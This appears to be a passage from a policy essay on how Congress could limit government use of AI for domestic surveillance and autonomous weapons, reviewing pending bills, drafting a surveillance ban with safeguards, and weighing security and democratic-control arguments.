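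The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, supports the bill as a check on AI-enabled power. It argues that location histories and browsing records are of little use if an analyst must read them one by one, but that AI can combine millions of them into a picture of each person's movements, contacts and beliefs. Limiting what agencies can collect would therefore limit what AI can do for them, without restricting AI itself.

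This approach is sensible, partly because the law would not go out of date each time AI improved. But the foundation acknowledges that companies could still volunteer most customer data, except location records, without a warrant. SHAMROCK depended on companies voluntarily handing over telegrams. The ban on purchases also does not cover the government's own records, such as the Social Security files that DOGE wanted.

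The House passed a similar ban on buying data in 2024, but the Senate never acted on it (House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, *Statement for the Record*, 2026). In that statement, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a former CIA analyst, told House Democrats in June 2026 that federal agents were using purchased and public data to track migrants and Americans who opposed Trump's policies. The news headlines he cited mostly concern immigration enforcement and ordinary policing, so they support the claim about migrants better than the one about Trump's opponents.

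The other main proposals concern the military. Two weeks after the Pentagon declared Anthropic's AI a security risk, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", or to kill with autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

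The ban on monitoring applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it covers purchased data. But the department's own lawyers would decide what counts as a legal basis. The bill also forbids using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, so that prohibition might not apply if the monitoring had a second purpose, such as protecting a military base from protesters.

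Slotkin's bill is better drafted on weapons. It ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to a Pentagon directive "dated January 25, 2023". In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive, but the 2023 version would still apply under the bill.

| | Government Surveillance Reform Act | AI Guardrails Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies covered | Federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies | Defense Department, which includes the NSA |
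| Who approves watching an American | A judge, in most cases | The department itself |
| Records and notice | A record of each search of intelligence data and who was responsible | Notice to Congress within five days, but only for waivers of the rule on autonomous weapons |
| Who may sue | People with a reasonable basis to think that officials violated their rights | No provision |
| Penalties | Suspended access, reassignment, loss of security clearance | None |
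| Expiry | Section 702 would expire again after four years | None |

The surveillance bill is much more thorough, but it leaves each agency to investigate and penalize its own employees. An agency head who ordered a violation would be very unlikely to punish the people who carried it out.

Slotkin expected her limits to go into the annual defense bill, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Instead, the Senate Armed Services Committee mostly followed a bill from two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a policy of using military AI "to the fullest extent practicable", a requirement that operators be able to switch systems off, and a ban on using military AI for mass surveillance inside the United States.

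Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The text would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that these systems work as intended, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee.

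The Pentagon answers that its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance and fully autonomous killing, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. But guidelines last only as long as the officials in charge want them to. Later attorneys general loosened Edward Levi's FBI guidelines three times.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group where O'Keefe and Winter work, has looked at the executive branch more broadly. O'Keefe and colleagues mostly raise questions, such as whether people should be able to claim damages when the government uses AI to violate their rights, and whether AI systems could report automatically to Congress. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, one of the institute's firmer proposals, would give Congress a say over major government AI systems, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. It argues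 that such systems could do the work of many officials whose differing values now help to check the president.

### A one-sentence ban and its repairs

Suppose that Congress passed this sentence:

> No federal agency may use artificial intelligence for the mass surveillance of Americans.

Many members of Congress could vote for it, and it resembles the ban in the Coons and Reed bill. But presidents could get around it in most of the ways they got around the Watergate-era laws.

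A government lawyer could start with the word "surveillance", arguing that it does not cover buying data or searching files an agency already has. The agency could also run many small programs and claim that none of them was "mass", much as Reagan's administration reported the Tanker War one clash at a time. A second draft describes the act itself and drops the threshold:

> Neither a federal agency nor anyone acting for it may use automated means to search or combine records from any source about a person in the United States to learn that person's movements, associations or opinions, unless a judge has first issued an order naming that person.

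A judge has to approve the search beforehand because software could finish it long before a 60-day limit ran out, or even the seven days that FISA allows in emergencies. A serious drawback is that investigators often begin without a suspect, for example when they want to know which phones were near a bombing, so they could not name anyone in an application. Congress would probably add exceptions for such cases and for emergencies, and each exception would add wording that lawyers could interpret in new ways. Courts would probably accept the basic rule, since the *Keith* decision already requires a judge's approval for surveillance of domestic threats. A president could still argue, as John Yoo did in 2001, that Congress cannot limit searches for foreign intelligence.

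An agency could also ignore the rule in secret, as the NSA did in 2001. The next addition is a record that the agency does not control:

> Each agency must log every such search and the official who ordered it, and send a copy of the log each day to the Government Accountability Office.

Major Knight burned the records of the Cambodia bombing, and nobody outside the military had a copy. GAO is a good place to keep a copy of the log because the president does not control GAO. But the log would list everyone the government was investigating, so foreign spies would want it, and GAO would need tighter security and more staff with clearances. The president's lawyers would also object that he controls access to national security secrets. Presidents have generally filed the reports that Congress requires, but a daily list of intelligence targets goes much further, and a court might not uphold the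 requirement in full.

Someone then has to act on what the log contains. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, but a president could fire that official, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably can't prevent it. Senator Sam Ervin's bolder 1974 bill would have taken the whole Justice Department out of the president's control and given the attorney general a six-year term. In his June statement, Eddington pointed out that the plan depended on a clause limiting when the attorney general could be removed, and that a later Supreme Court could strike that clause down. Nineteen days later the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the main precedent behind the clause.

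GAO can't fill the gap alone. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so GAO could report an illegal search but could not order an agency to stop. The draft therefore turns to the people whose records the agency searched:

> Within a year, the agency must notify each person whose records it searched, unless a judge postpones the notice. Anyone whose records it searched without an order may sue the United States for $1,000.

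A notice would give people the proof of surveillance that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked. The Government Surveillance Transparency Act, another bipartisan bill, would require similar notice for subpoenas and court-ordered surveillance, according to FedScoop. H.R. 7901 would instead let people sue if they had taken reasonable steps to avoid surveillance, as some of the *Clapper* plaintiffs had. Judges might reject that because the Constitution requires standing and Congress can't waive the requirement.

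Notices carry less legal risk, but they could warn a real suspect if a judge refused to postpone one. Searching a million people illegally would cost the government $1 billion, which might deter an agency, although taxpayers would pay. An agency hiding a program would not send notices, so this repair depends on a complete log. A newer problem is that if software searched someone's records and no human looked at the result, the government could argue that the person suffered no injury.

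The next repair concerns money:

> No one may spend federal money on a search that this section forbids.

This would put officials at personal risk under the existing law against unauthorized spending. Courts are unlikely to reject it, because control of spending is Congress's strongest power. But it would probably do less than the cutoff that ended the bombing of Cambodia. Bombers are expensive, whereas the cost of analyzing one more person's data keeps falling, and an agency could hide that cost in a general computing budget. Careful officials might also give up lawful searches when unsure of the rule.

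After *Chadha*, presidents kept the powers that had come with a legislative veto. A drafter can prevent such a result in advance:

> If a court strikes down the logging or notice requirement, judges may no longer issue orders under this section.

The government would then lose the searches along with the safeguard, so its lawyers would have less reason to attack the safeguard. Courts usually follow such instructions from Congress, though not always. But a lawsuit by someone else could end useful searches overnight.

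The last addition deals with expiry and with later Congresses:

> The power to issue orders under this section ends after four years. The rest of this section has no end date, and only a law that names it can make an exception.

This makes the ban permanent but the permission temporary, so a president who wanted to keep using these searches would have to ask Congress for a new law, as supporters of Section 702 now do. The drawback is that an unrelated dispute, like the one over Bill Pulte's appointment, could end searches that most members wanted to keep. The final clause is meant to counter claims that Congress approved something by implication, which Clinton's lawyers made about Kosovo and Bush's made about wiretapping. Congress could still openly approve an abuse afterwards, as it largely did in 2008.

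The ban has grown from one sentence to eight, and few presidents would sign a bill containing all eight. If Congress could enact only some of the repairs, the log, the notice and the right to sue seem the most valuable. Together they would give people outside the government proof and a reason to go to court, as the importers had in the tariff case.

### New powers over AI companies

Some plans for AI safety would give the executive branch more power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

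Amodei had made a related case in June, when he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Amodei's June essay also proposed limits on the government, including on its use of AI and on domestic autonomous weapons, according to Ojha's *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*.

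The concern about overly broad power is justified. Trump stretched an emergency law to impose tariffs, and judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had stretched another law to punish Anthropic. A president who could block AI training might threaten to block a company that refused to help with surveillance, or spare one that cooperated. If evaluators worked for the president, he could replace them with loyalists, as he can with inspectors general.

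Congress could reduce these risks by defining the dangers narrowly, making the government prove them to a judge within days, and giving the power an expiry date. It could also bar officials from using the power in a contract dispute. But a narrow definition might miss a new kind of danger, and a judge might take too long to understand the evidence while a company kept training the model. Giving the government no such power would also be risky, because it might be unable to stop a company whose leaders wanted to use AI to take power.

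### How AI differs from the abuses of the 1970s

The reforms of the 1970s followed disclosures by insiders, reporters and courts. O'Keefe and colleagues list later scandals that also came out because employees spoke up, including the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance that Snowden revealed. They expect government AI systems to be built to keep secrets, and think officials may therefore prefer them for their most controversial work.

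The number of people who work on an illegal program can greatly affect the chance that one of them exposes it. Suppose that each person has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one exposes the program is about 86 percent. Cutting the number to 20, the reduction Rozenshtein gives for Maven, lowers that chance to 2 percent. The real odds are unknown, and someone who sees a whole program may be more likely to object than a clerk who sees a small part of it. But to make up the difference, each of the 20 would have to be almost a hundred times as likely to expose the program.

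Some of the remaining insiders would work for the companies that supply the AI. Asterisk supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report AI-related violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. If the Labor Department did not decide a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court. An administration could not block a complaint by ignoring it, though it could still issue a bad decision before the deadline.

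AI can also act faster than courts and Congress. Rozenshtein imagines military software that detects a foreign probe of the American power grid, chooses a response and disables the attacker's networks within three minutes. Leaders in Congress learn about the operation later that day from CNN. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit would be useless in such a case. Speed is less of an obstacle to controlling surveillance, because a government that wanted to suppress its opponents would probably have to watch them for months or years. The programs that the Church Committee exposed had run for as long as thirty years.

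Private companies build the most capable AI systems. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) argues that Congress has never really made technology companies answer to the government, and that they now have enough money and influence to overwhelm it. The situation in the 1970s was somewhat similar, since private companies carried the telegrams that the NSA read. Congress can also use the companies' role to limit agencies, by requiring AI suppliers to keep records of what agencies do with their systems and to refuse illegal requests.

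Regulating suppliers works only if the agency needs them. DOGE sorted the employees' emails with Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download and run, so Meta could not have refused to supply it. An agency with its own computers and a good open model could do without a supplier, so any duty to keep logs has to apply to the agency as well.

Logs of AI use are the strongest reason to think that AI could make some abuses easier to prove. An official who uses an AI system usually has to type an instruction, and the system can record the instruction and everything it did in response, which would make plausible denial harder. The Senate committee's defense bill would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

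But records are of little use if outsiders can't get them. Cato has been suing for documents about the FBI's violations of the Section 702 rules. In one case a judge ordered the bureau to process 28 pages by April 10, 2026. According to Eddington, the government sent 14 heavily redacted pages three days late and withheld the rest. In another case, the FBI found about 39,650 pages that might be relevant and proposed to process 250 a month after an initial batch. At that rate, processing them all would take about 13 years.

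Designers might also build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, an idea O'Keefe and others call "law-following AI". Such systems could replace some of the resistance that human officials now provide. Rozenshtein objects that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Designers would also have to decide whose reading of the law the system follows. A system that treated opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel as binding, as officials are supposed to, would have helped run the secret surveillance program of 2001.

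### Security and elected control

The best security argument against such limits is that other countries will not adopt them. China has invested heavily in military and surveillance AI, and a government that had to ask a judge or Congress before using its AI systems could lose to one that did not. Even the American bills reflect part of this argument. Slotkin's bill, for example, states that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their military lead.

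This argument is strong for weapons and network defense but much weaker for domestic surveillance. Letting the FBI search Americans' location records without a warrant does little to help the United States compete with China. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would still let officials use intelligence data to defend against cyberattacks, and it would not restrict most spying on foreigners abroad. Getting warrants would slow some investigations, as the Foundation for American Innovation concedes. The harm could go beyond a short delay, because officials misread the rules around FISA before the September 11 attacks, and rules on AI would be newer and harder to understand.

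The argument from elected control is harder to answer. Voters choose the president but not the civil servant who quietly delays an order. Rozenshtein sets out this argument well, though he rejects it. If the president should control the whole executive branch, as the Supreme Court has increasingly held, then software that applied the president's policies to millions of decisions would make the government more democratic. It might also be fairer, because it would treat similar cases more consistently than human officials do.

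Rozenshtein replies that some inefficiency protects people. Congress wrote harsh penalties assuming that officials would overlook minor violations, so using software to catch every violation would lead to far more punishment than Congress intended. He also argues that officials' professional independence helps prevent tyranny.

The argument for elected control is convincing when the policies are lawful. Officials do sometimes obstruct orders only because they dislike them, and voters who supported those policies have a right to complain. But a president's authority comes from elections that opponents are free to contest, and it can't justify using the government's data to make the next election less free. Congress could allow the president to automate permits and benefits while keeping strict limits on surveillance, arrests and the use of force. Tax enforcement would be harder to classify,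 because software that finds tax evaders could also pick out a president's opponents for audits, as Nixon tried to do with paper files.
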